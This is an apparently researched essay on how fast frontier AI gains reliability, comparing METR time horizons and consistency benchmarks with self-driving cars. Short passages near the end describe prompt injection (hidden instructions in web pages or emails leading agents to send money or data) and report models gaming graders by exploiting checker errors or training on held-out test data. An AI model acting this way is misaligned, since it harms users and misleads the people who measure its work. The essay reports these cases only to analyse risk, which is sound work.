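The length of tasks that frontier AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled every four to seven months. But that success rate is too low for most work, and nobody has a good direct measurement of how long a task AI can complete 99% of the time. Estimates of how long frontier AI takes to gain another nine of reliability run from about one year to just over three. Even the slowest estimate is faster than the rate for Tesla's driving system, which would take five and a half years at METR's 20-month doubling time.

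### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent then attempts the same task six times. METR fits a curve to the results of each agent:

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here S(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

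The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent takes, which is usually several times less than a person would need. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are for people new to the project, such as freelancers, so an employee who already knows the code would be quicker. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

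A model can succeed every time on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### The trend since 2019

The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025, with faster growth toward the end. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

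The best measured horizon rose from 59 minutes in early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to about five hours at the end of the year (Claude Opus 4.5). In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that it would reach 24 hours by December. By early March it was already about 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6), and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Going from 59 minutes to 12 hours in less than a year means a doubling about every three months. However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which is consistent with doubling times from under two months to over four.

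The interval is so wide because METR had too few long tasks. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, so the original tasks can no longer show whether growth is speeding up or slowing down.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times, including errors from failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were all wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

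Equal steps in human time may also not be equally hard for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Models therefore needed much less improvement to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks. This could have exaggerated progress while the best models were between 2 and 30 minutes, but it can't explain the fast growth since early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past 30 minutes.

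### Eight benchmarks and one road test

METR's July 2025 comparison covered nine sets of data, eight of them benchmarks and the other Tesla's driving record.

| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
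| Driving (Tesla) | about an hour | about 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind software but improving at a similar rate. Part of the gap may have been due to poor tools, since 75% of failures on one benchmark were traced to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential. A time horizon made little sense for questions about videos, because longer videos were hardly any harder for the models.

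Many of these estimates are rough. Several benchmarks had no data on how long the tasks take humans, so METR estimated those times. Where only a model's overall score was available, METR assumed that success fell with task length as steeply as on METR's own tasks. Researchers may tend to build benchmarks for abilities that are about to improve, which would bias the comparison towards fast progress. The benchmarks provide little evidence about management or nursing, two of the most common well-paid jobs in the United States.

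Driving was also the only domain where the data came from real use. Benchmark tasks are easy to run and score, so developers can train models on similar ones. METR doesn't know whether real work is just harder than benchmarks by a constant factor or whether AI also improves at it more slowly. Some of the difference between driving and software could therefore come from comparing real use with benchmarks, and AI might improve more slowly at real office work than at METR's tasks.

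METR addressed part of this problem in November 2026 with an update described by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such work, but a single round of tests can't show how fast they are improving at it.

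### What each nine costs

METR also publishes 80% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was 15 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists GPT-5's as 25 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. Up to March 2025, both horizons doubled about every 212 days. If the 80% horizon is a fifth of the 50% horizon and grows at the same rate, it reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later. That is a delay of 9 to 16 months if horizons double every four to seven months.

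METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate. If the scoring is wrong on one task in fifty, even a perfect model would appear to succeed only 98% of the time. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

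The simplest way to estimate a 99% horizon comes from Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed, as METR did for Tesla's cars, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work. The chance of success then halves with each additional horizon's worth of work:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of finishing a day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. This would happen if a long task were a chain of steps and failing at any one of them ruined the whole task. The horizon for any success rate p is

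T_p = h × ln(p)/ln(0.5)

The horizon at 99% reliability is 69 times shorter than the 50% horizon, and at 99.9% it is 693 times shorter. Each additional nine of reliability therefore requires the 50% horizon to grow tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. That takes 13 months if the horizon doubles every four months and 23 months if it doubles every seven, compared with about 66 months at Tesla's doubling time of 20 months.

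The constant failure rate does not fit the data very well. It predicts that the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but the measured ones are shorter. In February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that agents probably don't fail at a constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change during a task:

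S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the time scale. If k is 1, this is Ord's original model, and if k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. For AI agents, k was about 0.6. Better models failed less often throughout a task, but k, and so the shape of their curves, changed little.

With k = 0.6, agents do better on very long tasks than Ord first thought but worse on short ones, so high reliability is harder to reach. The table applies three curves to a model with a 12-hour horizon, about the level of Claude Opus 4.6. METR's curve uses the average slope from its tasks, which makes the 80% horizon a fifth as long as the 50% horizon. The ranges are based on doubling times of four to seven months.

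| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Doublings per further nine | Months per further nine | Months until it completes one-hour tasks 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3.9 hours | 10 minutes | 3.3 | 13 to 23 | 10 to 18 |
| METR's curve | 2.4 hours | 4 minutes | 3.8 | 15 to 27 | 16 to 29 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.8 hours | 37 seconds | 5.5 | 22 to 39 | 26 to 46 |

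The three curves agree reasonably well at 80%, where data are plentiful, but differ by a factor of 17 at 99%. Ord reports a larger gap, with the Weibull estimate of the 99% horizon one-twentieth of the estimate from METR's curve. METR's curve fits slightly better overall, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible beforehand, and he calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

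This uncertainty affects the level of reliability more than the comparison with driving. On any of these curves, frontier AI gains a nine of reliability faster than Tesla did at the rate METR estimated. But Tesla's faster progress between versions 13.2.9 and 14 would add a nine in less than 20 months if it continued.

### Random slips or missing skills?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Ruiqi Zhao, 2026) proves that a falling failure rate in METR's curves can't show that agents become more reliable as a task goes on. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within each task, but the rate is higher for hard tasks than for easy ones. The hard tasks produce most of the early failures, and the agent's successes on very long tasks come mostly from the easy ones. The failure rate in the average curve then falls with time, even though it stays constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this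 possibility in a footnote in 2025.

Repeated runs help separate the two explanations. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, requiring four successes in a row would make the 50% horizon four times shorter under Ord's original model. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which the horizon was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Zhao also cites a finding that all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-5's results suggested.

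A model with a 90% success rate is easier for an employer to manage if it always completes some tasks and never completes others than if it has a 10% chance of failing each one, because the employer can find out which tasks to keep away from it. When the failures are concentrated in certain tasks, raising the rate from 90% to 99% would also require developers to teach the model skills it lacks, and making it more careful would not be enough.

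Long tasks can also be harder from the start. In four experiments on two open models, Zhao gave each model a short and a long version of the same task. Accuracy on the steps that both versions shared was lower in the long version every time. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause of the drop. A two-hour task can therefore be harder than two one-hour tasks in a row, whereas Ord's original model treats them as equivalent.

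Human workers are not 99% reliable on these tasks either. Ord notes that METR's human testers succeeded about half the time at 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours, although METR says that many of them failed for reasons that don't apply to AI. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as these people. That horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Some of this speed comes from the method, because both success rates fall gently as tasks get longer, and a small rise in one can greatly change the task length at which they cross. But the choice of standard clearly matters, and a model could match people at a job long before it reached 99% reliability.

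### Two direct tests of consistency

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested the reliability of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted every task five times, across 165 general research tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agents' tools fail.

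The reliability score covers consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as broken tools and reworded instructions, and how well an agent's stated confidence matches its success. Over 24 months the score rose only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Agents became better at estimating how often they succeed overall, but on GAIA they were no better at telling which tasks they had failed. Most coped well with broken tools, but some still failed when the instructions were reworded.

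This seems to contradict METR's finding that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate. But the reliability score deliberately leaves out how often agents succeed. If p is the share of runs in which an agent completes a task, its consistency on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that always fails gets a perfect reliability score of 1. One that improves from 10% to 90% success on every task scores 0.64 both before and after, even though its failure rate has fallen ninefold. Accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks while the reliability score lagged. The study is good evidence that agents remain unpredictable, but it does not show that their failure rate is falling slowly.

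*Humanity's First Exam* tests whether models can answer easy questions correctly every time. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. A model tries each variant four times and passes the group only if all 16 answers are correct.

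| Model | Correct on a single try | Groups with all 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 49.7% |

The top five models average about 97% on a single try and 86% when all 16 answers in a group must be correct. If their mistakes were random, they would pass only about 60% of the groups. Here too, failures are concentrated in particular questions. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.9% of the questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% correctly all four times, so almost all of its errors are on questions it got wrong all four times. Across all 18 models in the study, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model never answered correctly and half from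 questions it answered correctly only some of the time.

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score for consistent answers from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

These failure rates are higher than they would be in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. They also checked that at least three out of four people could answer the original question in each group. Those people were right 91% of the time on a single try, less often than the best models. Kelly and colleagues did not ask them for 16 correct answers, so there is no human figure to compare with the 86%.

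The table also gives a rough idea of the pace of improvement. GPT-6 Astra failed 16.6% of the groups and GPT-6.2 Astra 7.6%, while Claude Fable 5.1 failed 50.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 26.3%. All four models came out after late July 2026, so each developer cut its failure rate roughly in half within about four months. If that continued, each would gain a nine in a little over a year, about as fast as Ord's original model predicts at a four-month doubling time. These are only two comparisons, and each score has a margin of error of four to eight percentage points, but both suggest that consistency is improving.

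### How fast experience grows

As with driving, the pace of improvement depends on the learning exponent b and the growth of experience g. For frontier AI, experience could mean the computing power that companies use in training, which grows when they buy more chips. Better algorithms have a similar effect because companies can train a more capable model on the same chips, and lower prices let them train and run more models for the same money.

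Time horizons limit the possible combinations of b and g, but can't separate the two on their own. Under Ord's original model, the failure rate per minute of human work falls by 70% a year if the horizon doubles every seven months, and by 88% if it doubles every four months. Waymo's disengagements per mile fall by about 24% a year.

| Learning exponent b | Yearly growth in experience for a 7-month doubling time | Yearly growth in experience for a 4-month doubling time |
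|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| 0.63 (fitted to Waymo's disengagements, 2015 to 2025) | 6.6 times | 27 times |
| 0.32 (aircraft factories) | 41 times | 660 times |

Waymo's test mileage in California grew only about 1.5-fold a year. If frontier AI's effective experience grew at least 6.6-fold a year, it could improve several times faster than Waymo's cars did, even if it learned no more from each doubling of experience.

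AI now adds to this growth by doing some of the research. In November 2026 METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks most of this acceleration probably came from AI doing research, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from going further.

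Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also writes that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The estimate is for general capability, so reliability may not have sped up as much. If it did, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and each further nine of reliability would take 7 to 11 months, depending on which of the three curves is right.

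## Do the features that slowed driving apply to frontier AI?

Frontier AI has gained reliability faster than driving software on the tasks researchers have measured. Whether it does the same in other work depends on how closely that work resembles driving. Mathematics with computer-checked proofs has almost none of the features that made driving slow. Choosing which research to pursue has one of them, which is that useful experience builds up slowly. Robots in public places and AI agents that act without supervision have most of them.

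### The case for the analogy

Karpathy told Patel that the gap between demonstration and product is largest where failure does too much harm, and that many jobs and industries aren't like this. He thinks production software is, and called the possible harm from a software error "almost unbounded". Software is also much broader than driving, which he described as one of thousands of things people do.

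Patel put the human standard at one mistake every 400,000 miles, or every seven years, though a typical American would take about 30 years to drive that far. He added that an AI writing code all day would do the same amount of work much sooner. At 30 miles per hour, 400,000 miles is about 13,300 hours of driving. A thousand copies of a coding agent work that many hours in just over half a day, so if they were as reliable per hour as human drivers, together they would make nearly two serious mistakes a day.

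This volume of work also speeds up learning. In one day, the thousand agents would do the equivalent of more than 50 years of one person's driving, so engineers could find rare failures much sooner, provided somebody notices them. The breadth of software is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because a company can hand over one kind of programming at a time, whereas a car has to handle everything on its route before anyone can remove the driver. Breadth matters more for general AI, which by definition has to cover most kinds of work.

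In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades. They distinguish AI methods from the products that companies build with them, and both from the adoption of those products. As an example, they compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Both improved through a loop in which better software produced better data. This took a few hours for AlphaZero but more than two decades for self-driving cars, because safety limited how much driving could expand in each round.

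They also reviewed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or insurance risk, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. They attribute this to safety concerns, since complex models can fail in ways that tests miss. For example, a hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests the tool was partly relying on the doctor's diagnosis. Slow adoption could also have other causes, such as newer methods predicting little better than old ones in some of these uses.

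Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about the scale of deployment. They write that it would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so it gives little reason to expect slow progress in what AI can do. A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts that AI is adopted slowly in safety-critical areas and that it is more capable than it is reliable, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use these points to play down AI's impact.

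Another argument for the analogy is that developers discover how hard some problems are only gradually. They can't learn how a car copes with debris until it can stay in its lane, and it won't drive far enough to meet many fire engines until it can cope with debris. Few people foresaw that protesters would disable driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that a Cruise car would drive into wet concrete. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI benchmarks to false summits, from which climbers see a higher peak.

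This argument explains why forecasts tend to be too early, but not by how much. It is also hard to test, because people can respond to any success by deciding that the task never required general intelligence, as they did with chess. The argument is weakest where the goal is fixed in advance. Mathematicians may find a famous conjecture harder than they expected, but the statement they have to prove stays the same.

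### What an error costs, and who can step in

A mistake in traffic can kill someone within seconds, and nobody can undo it. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 130 metres in the ten seconds a remote worker might need to understand the scene. The car must therefore deal with immediate danger by itself and can only ask for advice about what to do next.

A coding agent can wait overnight for an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a model that asks its user a question and keeps working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. If nobody replies, the model makes sensible assumptions about routine points but waits for an answer before making consequential decisions. Without time pressure, an agent can also use a larger model. Patel suggested that driving networks have to be small because they must react quickly, and Karpathy thought this was roughly right. Waymo's finding that vision-language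 models were too slow to control a car supports this.

Being able to wait for an answer helps an agent only if it knows when to ask. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer agents were no better than older ones at telling which general research tasks they had failed. Answering questions also costs money. If a thousand agents each ask one question an hour and each answer takes five minutes, answering them takes 83 people working full time. A change to a widely used website could make all thousand agents ask at once, much as the San Francisco power cut did with Waymo's cars.

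The severity of errors varies more in AI work than in driving. A failed proof wastes computing time, and a poorly chosen research project can waste months but rarely hurts anyone. Programmers can usually restore an earlier version of their code, but they can't take back customer records that have leaked. An unattended agent that can send emails, make payments and delete files is therefore more like a driverless car than a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor consider even travel-booking mistakes costly enough that agents can't easily learn by making them.

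Companies can reduce these costs by limiting what an agent may do. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving AI systems access only to what they need and making their actions reversible. Like a driverless car's operating area, a spending limit lets a company use a system before it is reliable enough for everything. It also has the same drawback, because the system gets little experience outside the limit.

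### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

It is easy to see whether one car trip ended safely, but it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show that a car rarely kills anyone. In work with a cheap and dependable check, an AI can be much less reliable and still be useful. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a checker always recognises a correct answer, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

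1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, ten attempts have a 99.9% chance of producing at least one correct answer. The real gain is smaller because models tend to fail at the same tasks every time. But even when every attempt fails, the checker rejects the wrong answers, so the user gets no answer instead of a false one.

An imperfect check also helps. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches nine in ten of its errors without rejecting any correct work. About 1% of the accepted work is then wrong. Review has raised reliability from 90% to about 99%, adding a nine that frontier AI would otherwise take between one and just over three years to gain. A safety driver does the same for a test car, but has to be in the car the whole time it is driving.

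Results can be checked more reliably in mathematics than in any other field. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge produced it with Anthropic's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

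The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof a day later, after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematical library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs accepted the proof.

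Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, so people could not have checked it by reading. On the day of Alpöge's release, another mathematician posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. One expert had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of the posting, people using AI models had reported problems in it.

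Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts to find the Riemann proof, even though checking was easy. Other results needed much less help. Torres cites a Quanta report that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October 2026, most from a single prompt.

A computer check covers only the formal statement, so somebody still has to make sure that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. They found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, so checking the code did not verify the written argument. Somebody also has to run the checks. In mid-November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard noted that nobody had yet done so for many of OpenAI's October results.

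### Research judgement, where checking is slow

Researchers often need years to find out whether a project was worth starting. Baig, Joren and Benton (*TASTE*, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research before the research is done. They had a model write the proposals and asked experienced researchers to score them from 1 to 5, discuss disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident.

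The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Most models' scores were statistically hard to distinguish from guessing, including those of two models that were among the best at general agent tasks. With only 92 pairs of proposals, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions.

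An AI that can write thousands of proposals gains little from doing so if it can't tell which are good. Suppose a research group has eight proposals and picks one by comparing them in pairs over three knockout rounds. A judge who is right 60% of the time in each comparison picks the best proposal 22% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. A judge who is right 77% of the time picks it 46% of the time.

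TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong themselves. Before discussion and filtering, the researchers' estimated agreement with one another was only 53%. A commenter on the forum LessWrong estimated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model used little reasoning and had no web search. More time might raise both scores.

A different test also found weak judgement. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with human papers published in 2026. The models chose similar topics and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI rated them furthest behind the human papers on expected success. Proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, which is evidence that the models weren't just finding good ideas that people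 had missed. The comparison somewhat favours people, because published papers come from projects that worked well enough to publish.

AI does much better at research when it can measure its progress. In August 2026, the same month as TASTE, Anthropic reported that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in other models. In a test on deception, their best method beat ideas from experienced researchers. Both studies were about AI safety, so the subject alone is unlikely to explain the difference in results. But choosing a proposal, as in TASTE, is a different task from developing a method.

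*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested the effect of a score more directly. Models designed machine-learning experiments, which a separate coding agent ran on a single chip. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best human attempt at each task served as the standard. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half as much computing to reach a comparable result.

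They then hid the score on four of the tasks.

| Model | Efficiency with the score | Efficiency without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Hiding the score cut each model's efficiency by half or slightly more, though with only four tasks neither drop is statistically significant. The newer model was 8 times as efficient as the older one with the score and 9.5 times as efficient without it, so in this small sample hiding the score lowered efficiency but didn't slow improvement. At the three-month doubling time that Jaffe and Sherburn estimate for the period since December 2025, halving efficiency would set AI back only about three months.

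This result may not extend to research with slower feedback, because the models could still run quick experiments and build their own tests, which Opus 5.0 often did with public data. In TASTE, models had to judge a proposal before seeing any result, which is closer to a laboratory's choice of a project for the next two years.

### How fast experience grows

Waymo gained driving experience slowly because it had to use its own cars. In mathematics, an AI can attempt thousands of problems at once and have a computer check its answers, so the main limit is computing power.

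Narayanan expects AI to gain experience more slowly from now on. In slides for a World Bank presentation, Narayanan writes that "Learning from the internet is over" and that AI must now learn by doing, and gives self-driving as the example. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten and may not want to share private data. AI might then have to learn some jobs separately in each sector, or even in each company.

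The strength of this argument depends on what AI has to do to learn a task. It can practise programming and mathematics inside a computer at any hour, and its mistakes there do little harm. It cannot practise managing a department this way, because a manager's decisions affect real people and the results may take a year to appear.

More copies of an AI can't fully make up for slow results. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a larger cluster of chips allows more experiments in each round, while a longer run allows more rounds of learning from the results. If it takes two years to learn whether a research project succeeded, a decade contains only five rounds, however many copies are working. More copies can cover far more projects in each round, but no project can build on results that don't yet exist. Driving is different because a car's mistakes usually show up at once, and Waymo's difficulty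 was collecting enough of the rare mistakes.

### Does one fix solve many problems?

Patel suggested that much of the delay in autonomous driving came from teaching cars to perceive their surroundings and to act sensibly in unfamiliar situations. Modern models already have much of this ability, so using them in a new job might resemble taking a working driverless car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. If he is right, frontier AI starts much further along the learning curve than self-driving cars did.

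Karpathy agreed that language models are more general than driving software, and that a special-purpose system may even be harder to build in some ways because it doesn't benefit from general training. But he doubted that the models generalise as well as Patel implied, and said that many gaps remain. *Humanity's First Exam* supports him on perception, since perception errors caused most of the models' wrong answers.

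Mathematics offers better evidence for Patel. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A model that had learned each technique as a separate trick would have struggled to combine them. The evidence from research judgement is mixed. The models that did best on agent tasks were not reliably better on TASTE, so general progress doesn't automatically improve every skill. But Jaffe and Sherburn think the rapid gains in designing experiments may have come from general progress, without any developer training for them directly.

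When models do fail to generalise, their failures can be as hard to anticipate as a self-driving car's. IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* argues that both kinds of system guess from patterns in their training data, so developers can't easily predict which inputs will mislead them. This similarity matters most for unattended agents and less in mathematics, where an unpredictable failure only leads to a rejected proof.

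### Machines, permits and liability

Each new driverless taxi is an expensive vehicle that needs a depot. Patel contrasted this with software, where another copy of a model costs little once a company has trained it. Karpathy agreed, saying that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world". In TasteVal, an average attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282, including computing, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

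Like cars, robots take time to build, deliver and repair, and they gain physical experience no faster than they can move. Driverless-car companies can also record thousands of people driving around their vehicles every day, whereas nobody has comparable recordings of people cleaning kitchens. But a robot in a fenced-off warehouse can stop whenever it is unsure, and a broken box matters less than a traffic accident. Warehouse robots should therefore arrive well before robots that look after children or the elderly.

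Regulators can also take driverless cars off the road, as California did when it suspended Cruise's permits. Narayanan and Kapoor believe the suspension was a big part of why Cruise fell behind Waymo. But they describe American regulation of driverless cars as light-touch, so it probably doesn't explain most of the delay before 2020.

Mathematicians can publish proofs, and most companies can use AI to write software, without a regulator's approval. AI in medicine faces barriers more like those in driving. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices in the United States, and the EU's AI Act sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Research is somewhere in between, because anyone may propose an experiment, but experiments that involve patients need approval, whoever designed them.

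Karpathy also expects questions about law and insurance to slow the adoption of AI. In many professions, a qualified person can avoid these questions by reviewing the AI's work and taking responsibility for it. These professions can therefore adopt AI early, but doing so saves only the time that person no longer spends on the work. A passenger can't review a car's decisions this way without becoming a safety driver.

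### Changing and hostile surroundings

Driverless cars have to deal with changing roads and occasional interference, but very few people try to make them crash. Unattended AI agents face more determined opponents, who can hide instructions in a web page or email to trick an agent into sending them money or private data. This method is called prompt injection.

In the simple model, a failure that happens once in a billion miles hardly matters, because it occurs only by chance. But an attacker who discovers a one-in-a-billion weakness in an agent can trigger it every time. Failures in the long tail are then no longer rare, and a good record under ordinary conditions is weak evidence of safety under attack. In this respect, unattended agents may have a harder problem than driverless cars.

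A proved theorem stays proved, so mathematics avoids the problem of a changing world. It can still involve an opponent, because a model trying to satisfy a proof checker may exploit an error in the checker, so the Riemann proof went through several independent ones. Research graded by a score has the same weakness. Jaffe and Sherburn audited every submission for cheating, and about a third of the violations came from training on data that the rules reserved for testing. They found no cheating in the leading models' final submissions, which they attribute partly to careful task design.

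### Can the system speed up its own development?

Better driving software lets a company operate more cars and collect more miles, but people still have to write the next version. Frontier AI can do part of the work of developing its own next version, and METR thinks this caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Autonomous driving had no comparable feedback for most of its history, but driverless-car companies can now use frontier AI too, so their progress may also speed up.

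Karpathy considers this nothing new. He told Patel that compilers, search engines and code completion have helped programmers build better tools for decades, while economic growth stayed on the same path. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise expect automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. O'Reilly quotes Narayanan as saying that even self-improving AI would follow the usual patterns of slow adoption.

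These replies are stronger against a sudden transformation of the economy than against faster progress in AI. Even a gradual increase in research speed makes effective experience grow faster, and in autonomous driving that experience grew slowly.

A better reason for caution is that AI has sped up some parts of research more than others. In TasteVal, models' efficiency has doubled every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also searched 540 of the models' submissions for a component absent from the published literature and found none. The human experts' submissions had none either, so the models were no less inventive than people on these tasks. But TasteVal gave every researcher a problem to solve. If AI takes over the experiments but remains poor at choosing problems,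 that choice will become the bottleneck, and speeding up the experiments further will help less and less.

### Which work resembles driving?

The ratings below are rough. The evidence is much better for mathematics and machine-learning experiments than for robots or unattended agents, and a single job can involve several of these kinds of work.

| Kind of work | Cost of an undetected error | Time to learn whether it worked | Growth of experience | Resemblance to driving |
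|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-checked mathematics | Low; the checker catches nearly all errors | Hours to days | Fast | Very weak |
| Machine-learning experiments with a score | Wasted computing | Minutes to days | Fast, limited by chips | Weak |
| Software that people test and review | Moderate; programmers can usually reverse it | Minutes to weeks | Fast | Weak |
| Choosing research projects | Wasted months or years | Months to years | Slow | Partial; slow experience but little danger |
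| Critical software released without review | High; leaks are permanent | Sometimes only after an attack | Fast if someone detects the errors | Fairly strong |
| Unattended agents with access to money or private data | High; often permanent | Seconds to months | Fast in simulation, slower in real use | Strong, with more hostile surroundings |
| Robots among the public | Injury or death | Usually at once | Slow; needs physical machines | Very strong |

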